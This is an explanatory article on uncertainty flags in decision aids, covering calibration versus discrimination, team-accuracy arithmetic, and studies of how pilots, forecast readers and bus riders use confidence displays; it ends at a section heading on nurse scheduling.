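# Uncertainty flags in decision aids: when they improve human decisions and when they do not

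## What is an uncertainty flag, and how is its effect on decisions measured?

A decision aid gives a person a prediction, an alarm or a recommendation, but the person makes the decision. Pilots, doctors and people who use language models to answer questions all rely on such aids, and all of these aids are sometimes wrong. An uncertainty flag is a mark that shows the user that the aid's output on a particular case is less likely to be right. Designers hope flags will help people follow the aid when it is right and reconsider when it is wrong.

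An aid for aircraft icing can give both an output and an uncertainty flag. Ice on the wings or tail changes how an aircraft handles, and pilots detect it mainly by looking, although they cannot see the tail. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that estimates the effect of ice from the aircraft's own behaviour and shows the pilot where the ice is or what to do about it. The same cockpit display shows how reliable the system currently is, and this reading changes during the flight. Suppose a pilot on approach sees a report of ice on the tail while the reliability reading drops. The ice report is the aid's output and the falling reading is an uncertainty flag, but the pilot still has to decide how to respond.

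An earlier simulator test of the aid suggests why the reading could be useful. Twenty-seven commercial pilots flew 20 approaches each, some with no aid and some with icing information that was right 70% of the time. Bragg and colleagues report one comparison in which pilots without the aid stalled in 30% of cases, while pilots with it stalled in 18% of cases when it was right and 89% when it was wrong. If those rates held over a 70/30 mix of right and wrong information, the aided pilots would stall about 39% of the time, more often than with no aid. If they could recognise the wrong cases and flew those as if unaided, they would stall about 22% of the time, so a flag could lower the stall rate by up to roughly 17 percentage points.

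A notice that the aid is right 70% of the time would not count as a flag, because it applies equally to every case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that operators who know only the aid's overall accuracy have trouble deciding case by case whether to follow its advice.

### The forms a flag takes

Some flags are likelihood alarms, which have more than one alert level. The levels differ in how likely the alert is to be true. A binary alarm has only one alert level. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested a likelihood alarm in a cockpit traffic display, where a red border meant a predicted conflict with another aircraft and an amber border meant "maybe".

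A confidence score is a number that shows how likely one of the aid's outputs is to be correct. Designers often print it as a percentage or draw it as an icon that fills up, as Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022) note in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*. A hedge puts the doubt into words, as when a language model begins an answer with "I'm not sure". A highlight marks the passage of a long answer, or the region of an image, where an error is most likely. A deferral message is a notice that the aid is withholding its answer on a case and leaving the decision to the person.

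An organisation can pair any of these forms with an escalation pathway, a set rule for who must respond to the flag, how soon, by what steps and with what authority.

### Flags about the aid and alerts about the world

An uncertainty flag warns about the aid's own output, whereas a hospital alarm warns about a hazard, such as a patient's deterioration. Much of the research on how people treat warnings deals with hazard alarms, but it is also relevant to flags because flags are detectors too, of the aid's errors instead of hazards. A flag can miss an error or appear on a correct output, and people who see many false warnings have the same reason to stop responding to either kind. The amber border is both kinds of warning, since it warns of an aircraft and also shows that the system cannot classify the case with much confidence.

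These findings apply only partly to uncertainty flags, though. A true alert points to a danger that the person can act on, whereas a true flag takes away the aid's support and leaves people to use their own judgement. That helps only if they do better than the aid on the cases where the aid is weak, a condition researchers call complementarity. Many alarms are also designed to detect rare events, while an aid may be wrong in three cases out of ten, as the icing aid was.

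### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an aid's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an aid is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the outputs it marks "70%" are correct. Discrimination is how well a flag or score separates the aid's wrong outputs from its right ones. An aid can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't discriminate at all.

An aid that handles 100 cases, gets 70 right and attaches "70%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give the user no information about which 30 to doubt. A second aid also gets 70 right, but it attaches "90%" to 50 cases, of which 45 are right, and "50%" to the other 50, of which 25 are right. It is just as well calibrated, and 25 of its 30 errors are among the cases marked "50%".

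The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct output has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The first decision aid has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and the second has one of about 0.74.

Improving calibration does not necessarily improve discrimination. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a language model, GPT-4.1, that picked puzzle pieces from a person's description. The model chose the right piece 53% of the time, but the probabilities it gave its choices averaged 97%. A statistical rescaling lowered that average to 53% and cut the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.44 to 0.16. The rescaled probabilities were no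 better at distinguishing wrong choices from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.64 before.

Calibration and discrimination also apply to what the user believes after reading the output. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) calls the differences between a model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answers the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. A model can therefore have a useful internal confidence signal that its output doesn't convey to the user.

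### Hits, false alarms and the cry-wolf effect

In alarm research, a hit is an alert when the danger is present, a miss is no alert when the danger is present, and a false alarm is an alert when the danger is absent. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts of a given kind for which the danger is present. For an uncertainty flag, the "danger" is that the aid is wrong.

Positive predictive value is the share of flags that mark real errors. It depends heavily on how common errors are, so even a sensitive flag can be wrong most of the time if the aid is very accurate. If an aid errs on 1 case in 100, and its flag marks 95% of the errors and 5% of the sound outputs, then over 10,000 cases it marks 95 errors and 495 sound outputs. Only 16% of the flags are correct. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) described the same problem for automated warnings, where even very sensitive detectors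 often produce mostly false ones.

Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance means not acting when it gives none. Wickens and Colcombe explain that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. After many false alarms, people may respond to alerts more slowly or less often, which is called the cry-wolf effect. In research on AI advice, reliance has a different meaning. Overreliance is following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, whether or not an alarm has sounded.

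In the 1980s, researchers began using signal detection theory to study fallible alarms and fallible people as one system. The theory separates a detector's sensitivity (how well it tells signal from noise) from its threshold (how much evidence it needs before it responds). Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated monitor and its human operator as two noisy detectors with partly overlapping evidence. Designers usually chose the threshold at which the machine performed best alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the pair, because the result also depends on how the operator monitors, and they advised designers to consider the operator's workload when setting the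 alarm. Error statistics for the machine alone are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform with an operator, and the same caution applies to uncertainty flags.

### What researchers count as an effect

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with rating scales, and it predicts behaviour poorly. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) cites people who reported high trust in a system but chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but still used a poor system, particularly under heavy workload.

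Agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the aid's output, is closer to behaviour, but it does not measure whether the output was right. A user who always follows the earlier aid, which attaches "70%" to everything, is right in 70 of 100 cases. Another user rejects 30 of the 100 recommendations because of the score, without knowing which are wrong. On average, 21 of those 30 are correct. If each case has two options, this user gets 49 cases right by following the aid and 9 by rejecting it, for a total of 58. The user's agreement rate now equals the aid's accuracy, which looks like well-judged caution, but the decisions are worse than if the user had always followed the aid.

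Poelitz and colleagues did something close to this with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and judged whether the AI partner had placed the right piece. One group saw a precise description of each chosen piece. A second saw the same descriptions, but the experimenters had used the answer key to add hedges to about half of the wrong placements. A third saw hedges wherever the model's measured uncertainty passed a threshold.

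| | Description only | Hedges on known errors | Hedges from the model's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | 85.7 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Right placements accepted | 78.6% | 73.7% | 60.1% |
| Wrong placements accepted | 57.1% | 36.4% | 50.2% |

Both sets of hedges made the AI sound less sure, by nearly the same amount. The well-placed hedges cut acceptance of wrong pieces by 21 percentage points and of right pieces by 5. The model's own hedges cut acceptance of wrong pieces by 7 points and of right pieces by more than 18. A study that had measured only perceived confidence would have found the two equally effective. (The participants stated what they would do and did not take part in a live game, so even the acceptance rates are intentions.)

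Overreliance and underreliance, like the last two rows of the table, separate cases where the aid is right from cases where it is wrong, but researchers calculate them in different ways. Suppose a person would have been wrong unaided, the aid is wrong too, and the final decision is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) show that one convention counts this as overreliance while another excludes it because the person may have made the same mistake independently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the user first disagreed with the aid. Percentages from two studies may therefore not be comparable even when they have the same name.

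Checking behaviour is what people do between seeing the output and deciding, such as opening the raw data or looking at a second instrument. Wickens and Colcombe recorded how pilots divided their gaze between the flying task and the traffic display. A flag should often prompt checking, but checking takes time from other work and does not improve the decision if the person cannot recognise the error on inspection.

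Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is the closest measure of whether decisions improved, but it weights all errors equally. When some errors are far worse than others, researchers can count the harmful outcomes directly, as McGuirl and Sarter did with icing-related stalls.

### What each experimental design can show

A complete test has three conditions: no aid, the aid without a flag, and the aid with a flag. Comparing the first two measures the effect of the aid, and comparing the last two measures the effect of the flag. Comparing the first and third also matters, because a flag can reduce the harm from a poor aid and still leave people making worse decisions than they would with no aid.

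Many experiments include only two of the three conditions: no aid, an aid without a flag, and an aid with a flag. The icing test with 27 pilots compared no aid with an unflagged aid. McGuirl and Sarter later gave 15 instructor pilots the aid's overall reliability and another 15 a continually updated confidence reading. The second group stalled less often, which is evidence that the flag helped, but without an unaided group the experiment could not show whether pilots did better with the aid than without it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants worked either alone or with an aid that gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. That design cannot separate the effect of the certainty estimate from the effect of the judgement.

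Some researchers compare each person's performance with and without the aid. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones, first for 60 trials alone and then for 200 with an alarm system. This design removes differences between people, but because the unaided trials always come first, practice could account for part of any gain. Wiczorek and Meyer also use a stricter comparison, with the aid working alone. In several earlier studies they cite, person and alarm together distinguished signal from noise less well than the alarm alone.

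Experiments also differ in when people see the aid's output. In a concurrent design, the output is on the screen from the start. In a two-step design, people answer first, then see the output and may revise, so the researcher can count which answers changed and whether they changed for the better. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used two or more steps, and 20 relied on lay participants. Two-step designs give a cleaner measurement but are somewhat less like practice. Committing to an answer first may itself make people harder to sway, and a pilot who meets unexpected ice may see the aid's report before forming any view.

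## What has to be true for a flag to improve a decision?

A flag can raise the number of right decisions only by changing which of the aid's outputs people accept and which they replace with their own judgement. Whether that helps depends on how accurate the aid and the person are on each kind of case.

### Team accuracy

Suppose an aid flags some of its cases. On each case, the person either follows the aid or works out their own answer and uses that.

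| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | Share of cases with a flag |
| a_F, a_U | Share of flagged and unflagged cases on which the aid is right |
| h_F, h_U | Share on which the person is right when deciding afresh |
| r_F, r_U | Share on which the person does decide afresh |

The accuracy of the person and aid together is then:

Team accuracy = f[(1 − r_F)a_F + r_F·h_F] + (1 − f)[(1 − r_U)a_U + r_U·h_U]

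The first square bracket is the person's accuracy on flagged cases. The person follows the aid on a share 1 − r_F of these cases, where they are as accurate as the aid, and relies on their own judgement for the rest, where they are as accurate as they would be alone. The second bracket is the same calculation for unflagged cases. The weights f and 1 − f are the shares of cases that are flagged and unflagged.

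In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the aid flags 200. It is right on 70% of the flagged cases (140) and 95% of the other 800 (760), so someone who always follows it gets 900 right.

| What the person does | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 900 |
| Decides every flagged case afresh, 85% right | 930 |
| Decides every flagged case afresh, 70% right | 900 |
| Decides every flagged case afresh, 60% right | 880 |
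| Decides 30% of flagged cases afresh, 85% right | 909 |
| Decides every flagged case and a quarter of unflagged cases afresh, 85% right on both | 910 |

Subtracting the accuracy of always following the aid leaves the gain:

Gain = f·r_F(h_F − a_F) + (1 − f)·r_U(h_U − a_U)

Four conditions must hold for a flag to improve decisions. The flag must mark cases where the aid is weaker (discrimination), and people must reconsider more of those cases than they would have without it (changed response). People must also do better than the aid on those cases (complementarity), and they must not start overruling good outputs that have no flag (no spill-over).

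The person doesn't have to be more accurate than the aid overall. Someone who is right on 85% of all cases would get 850 of 1,000 right alone and the aid would get 900, but together they would get 930.

### Discrimination and a changed response

If the aid placed its 200 flags at random, it would be right on 90% of both flagged and unflagged cases. A person who decided all 200 flagged cases afresh, at 85% accuracy, would then replace 180 right answers with 170, leaving 890 right answers in total. That is 40 fewer than with the informative flag, for the same amount of work.

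The puzzle study described earlier came close to this. Poelitz and colleagues found that the model's stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.5 on the turns that participants judged, so they separated correct placements from wrong ones no better than chance. It is not surprising that hedges based on the model's own uncertainty discouraged people from accepting so many correct pieces.

An informative flag achieves little if people ignore it, as the 909 row shows. The relevant comparison is with what people would have done without the flag. Suppose they already decide a tenth of all cases, 100 in total, themselves, with 85% accuracy. They gain 3 right decisions where the aid is weak and lose 8 where it is strong, so they get 895 right overall. If a flag led them to make all 100 checks where the aid is weak, they would get 915 right. Eight of those 20 extra right decisions would come from accepting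 the aid's answer in the unflagged cases.

The formula also assumes that the cases people reconsider are typical of their group. People may choose better, because they can see things about a case that the flag doesn't reflect. If they reconsidered exactly the 60 flagged cases that the aid had got wrong, and were right on 85% of them, the total would be 951.

### Complementarity

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can often make better decisions with an aid than without one just by following it, if it is more accurate than they are. A flag can help them do better than the aid alone only if they can improve on its answers in the flagged cases.

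In an early experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice trials, each worker did 40 test trials, first predicting alone and then choosing between their own prediction and the model's. Half the workers saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. The researchers also varied whether workers saw the model's prediction before choosing and whether the model lacked a piece of information that the workers had, which made eight groups of nine workers. They drew the test cases evenly from five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases were common.

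The scores were informative, and the workers responded to them. Workers who saw the scores chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see them chose it at about the same rate at every confidence level. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. The model was right on 75% of the test cases and the workers on 65%, and the workers were less accurate than the model even in the lowest confidence band, so h_F was no higher than a_F. There was little to gain at high confidence either, because the workers already mostly agreed with the model.

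Zhang and colleagues suggested that the same cases were hard for both the workers and the model. Telling workers the person's marital status, which the model lacked, did not help. But this may have given them little advantage, because in a separate test the model was 83% accurate without that fact and 84% accurate with it. The experiment also had only 36 workers on each side of the main comparison, so it could have missed a small gain.

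Shared errors also appeared in an experiment with wildlife photographs from camera traps. Such errors may help explain why, in a meta-analysis of 106 studies, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes that argument with a mathematical model. It measures how strongly the two partners' mistakes coincide and derives a level above which no rule using only their answers and confidence scores can beat the better partner. In 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, combining the two gained 4.2% on average below that level, but only 0.3% above it, a gain not statistically different from zero.

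The critical level varies with the task and with the partners' accuracy. The paper's simple formula for it holds only for similar partners who are barely better than chance. The result also does not cover new information that people bring in after seeing the two answers, so it does not apply to a doctor who responds to a flag by ordering another test.

People and machines do not always find the same cases hard. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had both classify 4,800 images. The correlation between a person's and a classifier's underlying confidence was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two classifiers. Pairing a person with a classifier often gave better results than pairing two people or two classifiers, though not always when the classifier was weak. A statistical model combined their judgments, so the study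 shows what such a pair could achieve but not how well a person would do by reading the classifier's output.

An aid may also add little because it uses the same evidence as the person. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the benefit of an aid into two parts:

Realised benefit = marginal value of the aid's information − penalty for using it imperfectly

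The marginal value is what an ideal user would gain from the aid on top of what they already know. It can be close to zero when an expert and an accurate aid read the same X-ray. The penalty can also be large then, because people may treat the aid's agreement as independent confirmation and count the same evidence twice. In the model, people who make this mistake do worse with a weak aid than with no aid when the evidence overlaps moderately. A flag could fail for the same reason. A radiologist who reaches the same answer as a flagged output may dismiss the flag, even though both answers rest on the same blurred image.

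### Spill-over to unflagged cases

Flags may make people doubt the aid in general. In the last row of the table, the person handles the flagged cases well and gains 30 right decisions, but then loses 20 by overruling the aid on a quarter of the unflagged cases. Unflagged cases are usually the larger group, so a small rise in doubt about them can lose many right decisions. In this example, the gain disappears once the person overrules the aid on 37.5% of the unflagged cases.

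Spill-over can also work in the opposite direction, when people treat the absence of a flag as a guarantee. This does no harm in the example, because the aid is better than the person on unflagged cases. But 40 of the aid's 100 errors are among those cases, and someone who would have noticed some of them may no longer look.

Using an aid can also change how people make later decisions. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) describe users who start accepting advice automatically or grow tired of alerts, and others who learn when an aid is reliable. These changes can bias a trial that shows the same person the aid on some cases and hides it on others, because the aid has already influenced how that person decides without it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such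 changes.

### When a check is worth its cost

Deciding afresh takes time. In the best row of the table, 200 checks produce 30 extra right decisions, or 0.15 per check, which equals h_F − a_F. If a check takes five minutes, each extra right decision takes about 33 minutes of checking. A clinic might accept that for a cancer diagnosis but not for a routine form.

Some errors are also worse than others. Let p be the probability that an event is real, C_FA the cost of acting when it is not (a false alarm) and C_miss the cost of failing to act when it is. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C_FA and the expected cost of not acting is p·C_miss, so a person should act when:

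p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 20%.

For an uncertainty flag, the event is an error by the aid and the action is a check. In the worked example, 30% of flagged outputs and 5% of unflagged ones are wrong. If a check always finds the error, flagged outputs are worth checking when a missed error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless check, and unflagged outputs when it is more than 19 times as bad. The flag changes what people should do only between those two ratios, where they should check only the flagged outputs. Below 2.3 they should check nothing, and above 19 they should check everything. *A reproducible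 open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses the same 5% and 30% thresholds as the ends of its range for sending a sample to an expert or for further tissue tests.

Vickers and colleagues also use the threshold to calculate a score called net benefit, which is true positives (errors found) minus false positives (needless checks), with false positives weighted by their harm relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 20%, a needless check counts a quarter as much as an error found. Checking the 200 flagged outputs finds 60 errors and wastes 140 checks, for a score of 60 − 35 = 25. Checking all 1,000 outputs scores 100 − 225 = −125.

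A signal that is too weak to justify action alone may justify it when combined with the person's own evidence. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an aid each detect 70% of cases and wrongly suspect 1% of healthy people. One positive finding raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1% if the doctor's and the aid's errors are independent. If treatment is justified only above a probability of 20%, the doctor should treat only when both findings are positive.

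How much people look further also depends on the effort it takes. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives advice and then chooses how much more information to gather. In the model, advice can make decisions worse on average when the world has three possible states, but not when it has only two, such as disease or no disease. This result leaves out the effort of gathering the information. A missing flag might do similar harm if someone took it to mean that another look was not worth the trouble.

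### Weak signals and misread signals

When a flag fails to improve decisions in an experiment, it may have contained little useful information, or people may have used it badly. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing people with an ideal user, who knows the statistics of the task and always chooses the action with the best expected result. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calculates the ideal user's score without a display and then with it. The difference, called the value of information, is the most that the display could add to an ideal user's score.

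Their example is a decision about salting a parking lot. Salting when it does not freeze loses 10 points and failing to salt when it does loses 100, so salting is the better choice when the chance of freezing is above 10/110, or about 9%. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. An ideal user who sees only "5°C" knows just the overall chance of 8%, never salts and loses 7.96 points per forecast on average. An ideal user who also sees the uncertainty salts on the two riskier kinds of day and loses 5.69, so the uncertainty display is worth 2.27 points per forecast. If real users gain less, they may have failed to tell the forecasts apart (belief loss) or told them apart and still chosen badly (optimisation loss).

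*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to AI advice. Its ideal user chooses case by case between the AI's answer and the person's initial answer. Real users can fall short by following the AI too often or too rarely overall (reliance loss), or by following it on the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

In the example of 1,000 cases, someone who reconsiders only 60 flagged cases gets 909 right instead of 930 because they check too few. Someone who reconsiders 200 cases chosen at random checks the right number but gets only 890 right, because the aid is better on most of them.

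Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little by consulting both. No flag could have produced much complementarity there. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law-school admission questions, people using the AI did beat both the AI alone and people alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI too often, yet this cost them little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have recovered little. (These results use an optimistic estimate of the ideal user's score, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.)

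The same group later measured how much an aid adds to what people already know. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 421 people house-price predictions from one of two almost equally accurate models. One model used two features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret. That model reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, and the other reduced them by 5.96. The difference was small even though the researchers had designed the task to produce one.

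An analysis of a deepfake-detection experiment found that people left much of the value of a model's predictions unused. The predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, but the decisions of people who had seen them contained only about 30%.

Wording can also make a signal less useful, even to someone who interprets it correctly. If a model writes "I'm not sure" both on answers that are right 40% of the time and on answers that are right 80% of the time, even an ideal reader cannot tell from the hedge which group an answer belongs to. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates the ideal user's score from the information as the model phrases it.

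## Do people understand uncertainty indicators, and does the format matter?

People often misread uncertainty indicators, and the format affects both how they misread them and what they decide. Weather and climate researchers have studied this longest. Their forecasts describe uncertainty about the world rather than about a decision aid's errors, but in both cases readers have to judge how much doubt a word, number or picture conveys.

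### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses probability words with set meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people to read sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the intended probability. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

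Some participants saw only the words, some could also open a table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each word. With the printed ranges, 41% of estimates fell outside the panel's definitions, compared with 53% without them. The median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were both 33% without the ranges, but 24% and 17% with them. The ranges also reduced the share of people who put some of the terms in the wrong order, from 64% to 50%. Each person interpreted a given word similarly across sentences, but people differed widely from one another. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not consistently explain these differences.

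*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms, such as "very likely", as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the study, printing the numerical ranges beside the terms raised the share of readings that matched the panel's definitions from 27% to 40%, so most were still wrong. For "very likely", the share rose from 19% to 37%.

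Another remedy is to define the words as people already use them. Budescu reports that definitions based on American participants' everyday usage matched about 40% of the estimates from British and Australian participants, while the panel's definitions matched 26%.

If users of a decision aid also read its labels as closer to 50% than intended, they will doubt its strong outputs too much and its weak ones too little. Labels such as "very likely correct" and "likely correct" may then barely change which answers people check, even when the labels are informative. A language model's "I'm not sure" is even harder to interpret, because there is no agreed probability range to print beside it.

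### Intervals and forecast cones

An interval gives a range of outcomes and sometimes the probability that the true value will fall inside it. Suppose a forecast gives tomorrow's high as 70°F, with a range of 64°F to 76°F. Some people take 64°F for the overnight low, so they misread the number and miss that the forecast is uncertain. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this a deterministic construal error, in which people read a graphic of uncertainty as showing something definite.

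People can make the same mistake with the forecast cone on hurricane maps. The cone encloses the probable path of the storm's centre, and it widens because forecasts become less certain further ahead. Someone who mistakes the cone for the storm itself will think that the storm will grow and that towns outside the cone are safe. Similarly, if an aid shaded the area of a medical scan where it was uncertain, a doctor could mistake the shading for the extent of a tumour.

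Interval width can also mislead people who do read it as uncertainty. A 95% interval is wider than an 80% interval from the same forecast, but more likely to contain the true value. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues found that people perceive wide intervals as uncertain, even though a scientist can predict a wide interval with great certainty.

Intervals can still help. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) compared temperature intervals with single-value forecasts in three experiments. People who saw intervals were better at identifying unreliable forecasts, were more decisive and expected a narrower range of outcomes. Their range was narrower because people who see only a single number know that forecasts can be wrong but have to guess by how much.

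### Chances of freezing and the decision to salt roads

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people play the manager of a road maintenance company to study whether uncertainty information improves choices. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) describes three of these experiments in detail.

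In the first study, 304 students decided on each of 120 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money, and not salting cost $6,000 if it froze, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Students who managed their budgets well won a few real dollars.

All four groups saw the expected overnight low. One group saw only that, and another also saw a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% rule. The other two also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. That chance works much like an uncertainty flag. If the expected low is 35°F and the chance of freezing is 20%, there is a 20% chance that the forecast is wrong about whether it will freeze.

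The forecasts were off by 3.3°F on average in one half of the game and by 6.5°F in the other. The table shows results for the 150 students who had the more accurate forecasts first. The losses are how much the average expected cost per night exceeded that of the best possible decisions.

| What students saw | Loss with better forecasts | Loss with worse forecasts | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
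| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Both groups that saw the chance of freezing made significantly better decisions than the group that saw only the temperature. The group given advice did not, although following it every night would have given ideal results.

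The numbers helped most when the forecasts were poor. Both halves of the game used the same sequence of forecast temperatures, so only the percentages and frequencies showed that a freeze had become more likely. On a set of nights when salting was right in both halves, students who saw these numbers salted more often as the forecasts got worse (72% of the time, up from 64%), while the others salted less often (58%, down from 63%), perhaps because they had lost faith in the forecasts.

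But the format made no significant difference to the decisions of students who started with the worse forecasts, even after the forecasts improved. Percentages also made some errors more common. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw percentages wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. They made up for this with less unnecessary salting when the chance was lower.

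### Bus times and the value of detail

A single percentage is enough when the only question is whether one event will happen, but people deciding when to leave for a bus need to know the chance of missing it for each time they could leave. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested ten ways of showing a predicted arrival. Each of the 408 participants used one display for 40 decisions. They earned coins for time at home or at their destination, lost coins for time at the stop, and saw the outcome after every choice.

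A dot plot shows the forecast as a set of equally likely arrival times. If it has 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, so someone who sees three dots before the eight-minute mark can tell that they have a 15% chance of missing the bus if they reach the stop at eight minutes. A cumulative plot shows the chance of still catching the bus as a curve that falls with time. Other participants saw an interval, a smooth probability curve, or a sentence giving a time and a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would arrive then or later.

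By the last trial, participants with 50-dot plots made decisions worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff. Their decisions were more consistent than those of people who saw only a single predicted time, and their payoff was 5 percentage points higher. Cumulative plots did nearly as well, though earlier researchers had thought the public would find them hard to understand. Sentences that gave a 60% or 99% probability came close to the 20-dot plot, but those that gave 85% were little better than no uncertainty information. The interval plot also did relatively poorly.

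Fernandes and colleagues think the sentences worked unevenly because each gave only one probability. A rider going to an important meeting might want a 99% chance of catching the bus, while someone meeting friends might accept 85% to avoid a long wait. Both can find the odds they want on a dot plot, whereas a sentence helps only riders whose preferred risk matches the one it gives. People may decide less well at a real bus stop, where they have less time to study a display and do not get a score after each choice.

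People can also mistake other information for a sign of uncertainty. In pilot tests, some participants thought a label showing how late a bus was running indicated uncertainty in the forecast. The forecast already took the delay into account, so the researchers removed the label.

### What each format lets a reader do

| Format | What a reader can do | How a reader can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Compare the chance with a threshold for acting | Dismiss a small chance that still justifies action |
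| Frequency, such as 20 out of 100 | Do the same, and see which set of cases the number describes | Dismiss a small chance, as with a percentage |
| Colour | Pick out doubtful cases at a glance | Rely on a cut-off that does not suit the costs of the decision |
| Interval | See the range of plausible values | Take the ends for definite highs and lows, or look at height instead of width |
| Words | Get a rough idea without using numbers | Read strong terms as too close to 50% |
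| Dot plot | Count the chance of any outcome of interest | Estimate less precisely when there are too many dots to count |

Percentages and frequencies led to similar decisions in the road experiment. LeClerc suggests that percentages are easy to understand in weather forecasts because people know there have been many similar nights. People have no such familiar set of cases for interpreting a decision aid's confidence in a diagnosis, so a frequency may help more there. To present a frequency, the designer must also say which cases count as similar.

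There is less evidence about colour. Fröhlich and colleagues studied ten construction experts who used a planning aid, and found that they adjusted their confidence and reliance to the reliability shown. The researchers recommended combining traffic-light colours with more detailed reliability information and explanations. But colours have the same weakness as the bus sentences, because the designer chooses the cut-off. If an amber light appears only when an answer has at least a 20% chance of being wrong, it won't warn someone who should check at 5%.

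### Forecast uncertainty in nurse scheduling

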